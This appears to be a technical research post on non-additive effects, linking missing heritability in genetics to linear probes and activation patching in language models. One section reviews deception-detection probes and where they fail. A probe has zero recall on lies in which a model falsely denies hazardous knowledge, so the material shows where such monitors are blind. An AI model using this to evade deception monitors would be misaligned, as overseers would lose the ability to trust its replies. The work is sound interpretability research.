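For height, a phantom share of 61% is possible only if siblings' shared environment accounts for 39% of the variance. Stringer and colleagues considered such figures unreasonable, and noted that adoption studies tend to support the genetic estimates from twins. Their objection depends on the twin correlations, because large phantom heritability doesn't require much shared environment if identical twins correlate more than twice as strongly as fraternal twins.

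The last column relaxes the assumption that pathway levels vary independently. One gene often affects several pathways, so their levels may rise and fall together. A positive correlation makes several pathways behave more like one and reduces the interaction variance, while a negative correlation increases it. In a model with two pathways, moving their averages one standard deviation apart roughly halves the phantom share, because one pathway is then usually the limiting one. Stringer and colleagues also questioned the model's biology, since experiments on metabolism usually find that many enzymes jointly control the rate of a pathway.

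### Estimates from DNA

Studies of unrelated people avoid the twin formula, and Zuk and colleagues had proposed an estimator that uses only distant relatives. Hivert, Sidorenko and colleagues analysed 70 traits in 254,679 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, in *Estimation of non-additive genetic variance in human complex traits* (2020). They tested whether pairs of people with slightly more similar DNA also had more similar traits. On average across the traits, additive effects of common variants explained 20.7% of the variance. Dominance, the interaction between a person's two copies of the same locus, explained 0.1%. Interactions between pairs of loci explained 5.8%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

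The estimate for pairs is much less precise than the one for dominance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 12.2%, so the data are compatible with no interaction variance and with interaction variance more than half as large as the additive variance. The method also loses a larger share of the interaction variance than of the additive variance when it uses a nearby marker in place of the causal variant. If the squared correlation between each marker and its causal variant is 0.8, the method captures 80% of the additive variance but only 64% of the pairwise variance. Hivert and colleagues conclude that a precise estimate would need many millions of people, and that finding no epistatic variance wouldn't rule out functional epistasis.

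The gap for height has narrowed because researchers measured more variants. Kasapi and Stephan report that individually significant variants explained 25% of the variance by 2018. A study of 5.4 million people raised this to about 40% with 12,111 variants, according to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals reveals convergence between rare and common genetic associations*.

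The strongest evidence so far comes from *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study used whole-genome sequences from 347,630 unrelated people in the UK Biobank to estimate the additive variance from about 40 million variants at once, including many whose effects were too weak to detect individually. Across 34 traits, these variants captured an average of 88% of the additive heritability estimated from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points of this and rare variants for 20. For 15 traits with precise estimates, the results of the two methods did not differ significantly.

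For height, the sequences explained 70.9% of the variance, compared with an estimate of 88.2% from relatives. Most of the original gap therefore came from variants too weak or too rare to find earlier, rather than from interactions. The match was worse for some other traits, such as the length of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, where the estimates were 12.7% from sequences and 37.7% from relatives. Wainschtein and colleagues list several possible causes of the 12% that is still missing on average, including extremely rare variants, large rearrangements of DNA, sections absent from the reference genome, and interactions that inflated the estimates from relatives.

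The 88% is a share of the heritability estimated from many kinds of relatives, and twin studies usually give higher heritability estimates. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a geneticist's commentary on the new results, compares three DNA-based methods. All three give an average heritability of about 30%, while published twin studies of the same traits average 50–60%. The commentary attributes most of the difference to environmental effects in the twin studies. One of the three methods compares siblings who share different amounts of DNA by chance, so interactions would raise its estimate. Its average is still close to that of another of the methods, which interactions barely affect. This is useful evidence against large interactions, although the two methods covered mostly different traits in different populations.

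Body mass index may be an exception. In the figures collected by The Infinitesimal, the sibling method gives 39–55%, compared with 29–34% for the two methods less sensitive to interactions. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* compares a sequence-based heritability of about 0.3 with a twin estimate of about 0.7 and suggests that non-additive effects may be very important for this trait. For height, the gap is much smaller, with corresponding figures of about 0.7 and 0.8.

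Searches for particular non-additive effects have also found some. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* reports extra variance from interactions between neighbouring variants in all 25 traits it examined. But interactions between neighbours are the easiest kind to mistake for the effect of an unmeasured variant. *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale* reports 11 significant non-additive associations from a search through 1,952 genes and 55 traits in 395,517 people. These appear to be recessive effects, where both copies of one gene matter together, rather than interactions between different genes.

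As of 2026, the evidence suggests that most genetic variance in most human traits is additive and that interactions are not the main cause of missing heritability. How much interactions contribute to the remaining gaps is unsettled. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* notes that people on both sides accept a new study as decisive but disagree about which side it supports.

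### What carries over to networks

None of this shows that genes act additively inside cells. Huang and Mackay found that arbitrary ways of coding genetic effects that looked consistent with non-additive gene action also captured most of the genetic variation. They conclude that we can't infer how genes act from the relative sizes of variance components. The Infinitesimal's *Beneath the surface of the sum* makes the same point with simulated traits built entirely from pairwise interactions, whose heritability still looks mostly additive.

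Bristle number in fruit flies is a real example. Stringer and colleagues note that experiments have found many substantial interactions among the genes that control how many bristles a fly has on its body. But Hill and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the genetic variance in bristle number in fly populations is additive. A trait can therefore have substantial interactions and mostly additive variance, as the lamp does when its switches are mostly off.

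The reasons for expecting additive variance in people apply less well to networks. Most human variants have frequencies far from one half, whereas a random-mask experiment might remove each component half the time. Laboratory crosses are a closer comparison because they keep variants at intermediate frequencies. In a cross of several yeast strains, *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* found that genes explained 95–99% of the variance in ten traits, but their additive effects explained only 38–76%. A network researcher also can't dismiss an OR with many routes by pointing to the resemblance between siblings, and GPT-2 small has eight backup name movers for the IOI task alone.

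A gap between the summed effects of individual components and their total effect can have several causes in a network, as it can in genetics. The researcher may have left some components unscored, which corresponds to undiscovered variants. The output metric may combine two behaviours that use different components, much as one diagnosis can cover several diseases. The components may interact, or the measurement of the total may be wrong. Network researchers can measure the total directly by removing all the scored components together, instead of inferring it from a formula like the one used for twins. They still have to check that the removal didn't disrupt the rest of the network.

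Separate effects can also add up to more than the total effect. Zuk and colleagues describe experiments on mice and rats in which researchers replaced one chromosome at a time with the corresponding chromosome from another strain. Across dozens of traits, the separate effects typically added up to about eight times the total difference between the strains. The same kind of excess appears when a lamp is off and either of two switches can turn it on (an OR), and when a lamp is on and either switch can turn it off (an AND). Researchers therefore can't identify the mechanism from whether the sum is above or below the total unless they also know the starting state.

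## Checking a linear probe

A linear probe can often detect an OR perfectly, even though it only adds up weighted coordinates of an activation. But its accuracy on a property such as "this reply is a lie" is evidence only about whether a linear probe can read that property from the activations. Whether the activations contain the property in some other form, and whether the network uses it, are separate questions.

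### What a straight line can separate

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, each either 0 or 1. The four possible activations are the corners of a square. The line a + b = 0.5 separates (0, 0) from the other three corners, which gives an OR. The line a + b = 1.5 separates (1, 1) from the rest, which gives an AND.

No line gives an XOR. A probe with score w₁a + w₂b + c would need a positive score at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a negative score at the other two corners:

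w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0

c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, a contradiction. The best line classifies three of the four corners correctly, which is 75% accuracy if all four are equally common.

A probe does better on an OR than the additive share suggests because it applies a threshold to its sum. When both routes are active, the sum is 2 instead of 1, which is a large error for a regression but doesn't change a classifier's output.

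The XOR result also depends on the activation having only those two coordinates. If a neuron adds a third coordinate equal to ab, a linear probe can read the XOR as a + b − 2ab.

### A probe trained on one route

A probe can still miss one route of an OR if its training data don't represent that route well. Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts with the property and 1,000 without it. Of the positive texts, 900 use route A and have activation (1, 0), and 100 use route B and have activation (0, 1). The negative texts all have activation (0, 0).

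If a researcher trains the probe only on route A and negative texts, b is always 0 in training and gets no weight. The probe then finds every route A text and no route B text.

A probe may miss route B even when its training data includes route B texts in their natural proportion. One simple probe uses the difference between the average positive and average negative activations as its weights, here (0.9, 0.1). Route A texts then score 0.9 and route B texts score 0.1. The threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores is 0.41, so the probe classifies route B texts as negative.

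| Probe | Score | Threshold | Recall on A | Recall on B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on route A only | a | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Difference of averages, both routes | 0.9a + 0.1b | 0.41 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Equal weights | a + b | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Recall is the share of positive texts that the probe flags. AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. The first probe's AUROC is 0.95, which also looks good. Only the separate figure for route B reveals the problem, and the last row shows that a linear probe could have solved it.

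### Different kinds of deception

Deception probes show a similar pattern. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B by instructing it to be either honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on ten datasets covering different kinds of deception. With a generic instruction, the mean AUROC was 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using separate examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best instruction for each dataset from a list of deception types raised the mean to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they picked after seeing the test results.

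Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A linear probe could therefore separate deceptive from honest replies within almost every dataset, but no single probe tested worked well on all of them. Some of the near-perfect scores may come from cues specific to one dataset.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a more extreme case in Mistral Small 3.1. They trained a probe on direct lies and tested it two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Its recall was 0.99 when the model followed instructions to lie about itself, for example by claiming to be human, and 0.00 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. The 0.99 overstates how well the probe separated lies from honest replies. The AUROC on that dataset was 0.84, so the probe must also have flagged roughly 15% or more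 of the honest replies.

For the hazardous-knowledge lies, the AUROC was 0.13, so the probe still separated lies from honest replies but usually gave the lies lower scores. An XOR between deception and context would produce this reversal, though Moustafa and colleagues think the gap between their synthetic training data and the test prompts probably contributed.

Transfer between topics is a weaker test than transfer between types of lie. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer among lies about geography, science and history, but notes that the probe may have detected a template common to all of them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the stronger test, training each probe on one type of lie and scoring it on others.

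### XORs that a model has no obvious reason to compute

Language models sometimes encode the XOR of two features linearly even when the combination seems useless. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) took statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe did no better than the 75% accuracy achieved by computing OR instead, so the signal depended on what the model had learned.

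Replies to the post suggest the effect is not universal. One commenter ran a similar test on another model and found over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR. Another found that XOR accuracy in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. Commenters also noticed that Marks's small dataset made the training and test examples dependent on each other, which could explain why some other probes scored below 50%. Marks reran the experiments with 10,000 new inputs as a check.

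One proposed explanation is interference. If the network writes feature a slightly differently when b is present, a probe can recover the XOR from the difference, even if no later layer uses it. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) provides some support, using a small network trained to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs. A linear readout of its neurons can also approximate any other function of two inputs, including XOR. Based on the paper's coefficients, the weight vector for an XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input.

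This is a reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence that the model uses the property it detects. It is hard to see why a model would need to represent whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present, although one reply suggests that combining other features with "not" could help it handle negation.

XORs also give probes another way to fail. Suppose b is absent from every training example. Then a and a XOR b are identical in training, and the probe can't tell them apart. Code both as −1 or 1, and let the activation contain them with strengths s and t. A probe that keeps its weights small will weight them in proportion to s and t, so its score is

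(s² + t²)a when b is absent

(s² − t²)a when b is present

If the strengths are equal, the score is zero whenever b is present, and accuracy falls to chance. If s is twice t, the score falls only from 5t²a to 3t²a and keeps the correct sign. Marks found that the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was much less prominent in the activations than either feature, which may be why probes often generalise anyway. A probe trained to detect true statements on the "Alice" examples worked on the "Bob" examples, but transfer from plain to negated statements was worse.

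### Adding pairwise terms

A probe with pairwise terms can read an XOR directly from a and b. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with products of coordinates. Their version with terms up to second order is

score = w₀ + w·h + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)²

where h is the activation, each uᵣ is a learned direction and λᵣ is its weight. A single squared term is enough for an XOR, because (a − b)² is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. Using a limited number of directions also saves parameters. An activation with 5,120 coordinates has about 13 million squares and pairwise products, but ten directions need only about 51,000 numbers.

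Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part of their probe first and freeze it, so any later improvement comes from the added terms. On a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, their probes were up to 10% more accurate than linear probes for particular categories of harm in some models. However, Moustafa and colleagues found no consistent gain from second-order probes on new kinds of deception. A more flexible probe can't learn a route that is missing from its training data.

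Researchers also don't know how often language models store properties non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model with a non-linear representation of a variable that affects its behaviour, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes reported counterexamples to the strong claim that all concepts are represented linearly, which it distinguishes from the weak claim that some are.

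### Probes that learn the task themselves

The main objection to more powerful probes is that they may compute the property themselves instead of reading it from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its probes predicted parts of speech from a language model's activations. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could predict only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

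| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control. Its higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence of non-linear information in the activations. The last row shows that a non-linear probe can be more selective if its size is limited. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts a linear probe's selectivity from a non-linear probe's and treats a negative difference as a sign that the extra capacity captured spurious patterns.

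Control tasks give each word a fixed random label. Activations usually identify the word, and therefore contain information about its label. This is a weakness because, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out, control tasks assume that activations contain no such information.

The control should target the shortcut that a probe might use. To check whether its probes relied on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in its main comparison beat this control. Shuffling labels within each route would similarly test whether a probe does more than identify the route.

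### Testing whether the network uses the property

Interventions test more directly whether a network uses the information a probe finds, but they can also give misleading results when the method is flexible. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and learns a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then swaps one variable's value between two runs and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

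Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm passes this test on every network that solves the task. The proof needs fairly weak conditions, chiefly that each layer preserves all information about the input and can still lead to any output. In experiments, an algorithm for indirect object identification matched even randomly initialised models, which can't do the task, with 100% accuracy. But the maps failed on names outside their training data, so testing on new cases can expose some of these false matches.

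Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. They looked for a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B as it added two-digit numbers. They found a plane within which changing the activation altered the tens digit as if the carry had changed. But removing that plane reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average.

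The researchers concluded that the map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separated sums with a carry from sums without and another that changed the answer by ten. To check this, they moved activations to many points in the plane and recorded the outputs. The two directions were at right angles. For a feature the model does use, by contrast, real inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. Removing the plane had little effect, but this is weaker evidence because other components may have compensated.

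Deception probes have the same problem, since a direction that detects a property well may not control it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports this difference between detection and control.

### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, because they can show that the later ones are unnecessary.

1. Measure recall separately for each route, using the threshold that the probe will have in practice. Small groups leave much uncertainty. If a probe finds none of 30 route B examples, its true recall could still be about 10%, while none of 100 lowers that limit to about 3%. If the routes are unknown, the inputs need grouping first.

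2. Retrain the linear probe with enough examples of every route, then add pairwise terms. If retraining alone restores recall, the training data were at fault. If only the pairwise terms restore it, and a control with shuffled labels shows no similar gain, the property probably depends on a combination of signals.

3. Train on route A and test on route B, then do the reverse. An AUROC near 1 suggests a common direction or a common superficial cue, while one near 0.5 suggests separate directions. A value well below 0.5 means that the direction reverses between routes.

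4. Intervene on the directions that passed the earlier checks. Removing one may have no effect if the other route is enough, so the researcher should also remove both together and compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

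## Checking scores from patching one component at a time

Removing one direction from an activation, or patching a whole head or layer, may have no effect because a second route carries the same signal. A researcher can often tell what kind of mechanism is present by comparing the results of patching by noising and by denoising.

### What noising and denoising each find

Suppose every part of a mechanism is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the output is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The table shows how much the output falls under noising and rises under denoising.

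| Mechanism | Noise one part | Noise all parts | Denoise one part | Denoise all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½A + ½B | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| (A AND B) OR (C AND D) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, noising misses the OR and denoising misses the AND. For the sum, the two directions agree.

The last row shows that even testing in both directions can fail. Noising A has no effect because C and D still work, and denoising A has no effect because B is still noised. The same is true of the other three parts, so all four score zero in both directions. A researcher has to noise one part from each pair, such as A and C, to see any loss.

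Scores also depend on the order of the layers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects both words and nothing else needs to be restored. A high denoising score may therefore belong to the last step of a chain whose earlier steps all score zero.

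### Overdetermination, preemption and self-repair

Philosophers met the OR problem while trying to define causes. On the counterfactual theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard counterexample to neural networks. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw seems to have caused the break. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed.

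Backup heads are a case of preemption, because the main head's activity keeps the backup from contributing. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination. Parallel causes in a network usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference. Denoising can't distinguish preemption from simultaneous overdetermination, since in both cases either component alone is enough to produce the effect. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the second component already contributes in the intact model.

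The backup heads in GPT-2 small were the first known example of self-repair, and Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher replaces the layer's output and lets later layers respond.

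They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer also removes its input to later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. After they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a component with a direct effect of 1 would still show a loss of about 0.3, so self-repair of this size reduces a noising score but does not bring it to zero.

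Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models running on ordinary training text. They measured self-repair as the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted the correct token more strongly after the removal.

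Part of the effect came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes and stop doing so when the head is removed.

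This cancelling can look like an OR even when there is no second route. Suppose head P adds 1 to a logit and neuron N responds to P by subtracting 0.7, so together they add 0.3. Removing P lowers the logit by 0.3, because N then has nothing to cancel. Removing only N raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops, or 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.7. Two redundant routes also give a positive interaction. The single scores help to tell the cases apart, because N's is negative while a redundant route normally scores zero or slightly above.

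Two later studies suggest that much self-repair works this way. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They changed these core neurons gradually, from their value on the original statement to their value on a version with the opposite truth value. A backup that switches on should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions of later units changed roughly in a straight line:

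contribution = own + γλ

Here λ runs from 1 (the original value) to −1 (the opposite value), "own" is a constant, and γ is the coupling strength. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the core neurons in the intact model and opposes them less as their signal weakens. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at two values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is stronger evidence against a sudden switch than against a gentle curve. The main experiments also cover only one task.

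Ahmad and colleagues also tested the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, where the responses of seven of the ten heads they could test each followed a straight line with a negative slope. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similarly gradual response in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more and heads that suppress copying became nearly inactive.

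Neither study rules out real redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for finding backups, reports that removing the three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

### Four runs that explain the difference

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived an exact relation between the noising and denoising scores. It needs four runs, one for each combination of the component's value (clean or corrupted) and the prompt that the rest of the model processes (clean or corrupted).

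| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest clean | Y₁₁ (clean run) | Y₁₀ (noised run) |
| Rest corrupted | Y₀₁ (denoised run) | Y₀₀ (corrupted run) |

The noising score is Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ and the denoising score is Y₀₁ − Y₀₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

noising score = denoising score + INT

INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

INT is the interaction between the component and everything that reaches later layers without passing through it. Both scores measure the effect of changing the component from its corrupted value to its clean one. They differ only in the state of the rest of the model, so INT measures how much the component's effect depends on that state.

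Three quantities limit its size:

|INT| ≤ (distance the component moves) × (distance the rest moves) × (maximum curvature)

The distances are between the clean and corrupted activations. Curvature is how quickly the output's sensitivity to one change varies with another change. If the later layers respond linearly, the curvature is zero and the two scores are equal. If the output is a product of one signal from the component and one from the rest, INT is the product of the two signals' changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads from their clean to their corrupted values and found that INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as this account predicts.

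INT is easy to misread because it can have the opposite sign from the interaction defined earlier. For the lamp with two switches joined by an OR, if one switch is the component and the other is the rest, INT = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, while the interaction is +1. The signs differ because INT measures what the component gains from having the rest switched on, while the interaction measures losses from removal.

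Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a separate term, xINT, for the interaction between components noised together. For two components, xINT is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses, so it matches the earlier definition and equals +1 for the lamp. Redundant parts therefore tend to have a negative INT and a positive xINT, while parts that depend on each other tend to have the opposite signs. This pattern can fail in a real network, because INT compares a component with the rest of the network and xINT compares it with particular partners.

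### How far the two rankings disagree

If INT were always small, the choice between noising and denoising would hardly matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking every attention head twice, by average noising score and by average denoising score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
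|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names change places | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | The first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

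In the Greater-Than task, the model should complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small use the same model and task, so the drop from 0.919 to 0.509 comes entirely from the choice of corrupted prompt. More distant prompts change the activations more, so INT can be larger.

The closest prompt is not necessarily the best one. Swapping the two names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so patching can't reveal the heads that detect the repetition. When noising uses the swapped prompt, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26, but when it uses a prompt with three unrelated names, one of them ranks second. Good agreement between the two directions can therefore mean that the prompts don't differ in the property the mechanism responds to.

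### What the scores miss in the IOI circuit

Comparing each ranking with the IOI circuit shows which heads it misplaces. The table gives average scores over 1,000 prompt pairs, in which the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The numbers in brackets are ranks among all 144 heads.

| Head | Group | Denoising score | Noising score | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
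| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising score of any head, but its noising score is nearly 90% smaller. L9H6 has the second-largest denoising score, but noising it improves the model's performance, so a researcher who kept the 26 best heads by noising would discard L9H6, even though it is one of the three name movers.

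Denoising has the opposite problem. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. These heads carry information about where a name is repeated. Restoring one of them in a prompt with three unrelated names has little effect, because the later heads can't make much use of that information alone.

These averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompt pairs is larger than the average score.

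### Backups that don't respond to the name movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues could test a prediction of the usual account of the backup heads. If a backup does the same job as the name movers, noising it should reduce performance more once the name movers are gone, which would give a positive xINT. Wang and colleagues had found that four of the eight backups closely resemble name movers. All four have a negative INT, as expected of redundant parts.

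Yet three of those four heads barely interact with the name movers. For L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, xINT with the three name movers as a group is −0.015, +0.017 and +0.009 respectively, so each head matters about as much with the name movers as without them. The fourth, L10H6, interacts noticeably, at +0.097.

The backup heads that respond most clearly don't resemble name movers. When the name movers are removed, the noising score of L10H2 rises from +0.05 to +0.31. The score of L11H2 rises from −0.36 to +0.24, so it goes from harming the task to helping it.

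This doesn't overturn the original discovery, because Wang and colleagues identified backups by their direct effect on the logits, while a noising score also includes the responses of later heads. The two teams also replaced the heads' activations with different values. But the result shows that a negative INT is not enough to identify which other component makes a head redundant. L10H10 matters much less when the rest of the model has the clean prompt, but the name movers don't account for the difference.

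A positive xINT needs the same caution. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive xINT, although the two groups do different jobs. The negative name mover L10H7 harms performance, with a noising score of −1.25. When L8H6 is removed, L10H7's score is −0.62, so about half of the harm depends on L8H6. As with head P and neuron N, xINT is positive because one component opposes an effect that depends on another.

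By contrast, xINT is negative for all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that feed it information about repeated names. The values range from −0.004 to −0.503. Their negative sign fits a chain in which each step needs the others.

### When groups cost more or less than their parts

Two MLP layers in GPT-2 small give a simple example of hidden overlap. In the Greater-Than task, the model's score is the average logit of the correct year endings minus the average logit of the incorrect ones. Removing MLP1 lowers this score by 0.374 and removing MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 24% more than the sum of 0.891. Earlier work had described the first few MLP layers mainly as a chain, in which removing two layers together would lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. MLP2 doesn't fit this pattern with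 either MLP1 or MLP3. Each layer has a substantial effect alone, so the redundancy is partial, unlike the complete redundancy in the lamp example.

Scores from patching a whole circuit can err in the other direction. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the circuit also had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. With the circuit intact, noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so those heads help the model. With the circuit already noised, noising them raised it by 1.08, so they must then push the output toward the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52.

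This complicates the common practice of judging a circuit by removing everything outside it. The loss of 1.44 measures what the other 118 heads contribute while the circuit is working. Their contribution changes sign without the circuit, so the loss can't simply be read as the amount of useful work the circuit leaves out.

### Why compiled models hide the problem

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers whose mechanism they already know. Tracr makes such models by compiling a hand-written program into a transformer's weights. It stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation uses only the variables it needs. Patching one variable then rarely changes the effect of patching another, so the two effects add up.

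Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in 129 Tracr programs. In 99 of them, it was effectively zero (below 0.00001) for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half the cases where patching had any effect. An interaction appears only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changes, for instance by comparing two counts.

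A method that ranks components by single patches can therefore do well on these programs without being tested on the problem that makes it misplace name movers in GPT-2 small. Mueller suggested building toy models that deliberately include overdetermination and preemption, which would be a harder test.

### Running the check

Checking both directions for all 144 heads takes 288 patched runs for each pair of prompts, plus one clean and one corrupted run. INT uses the same four outputs, so it needs no further runs. Gradient approximations need less compute but can introduce errors.

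A low rank correlation indicates that the choice of direction determined which components look important. The researcher should then examine the components that change rank most and keep any that score highly in either direction, as Mueller recommends. The researcher can use each component's two scores to choose what to test next.

| Noising score | Denoising score | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
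| Low | High | Another component can replace this one or compensates for its loss |
| High | Low | This component needs others to have their clean values |
| Similar | Similar | Little interaction with the rest of the model for these prompts |
| Near zero | Near zero | No role in the task, or a mechanism that combines ORs and ANDs |

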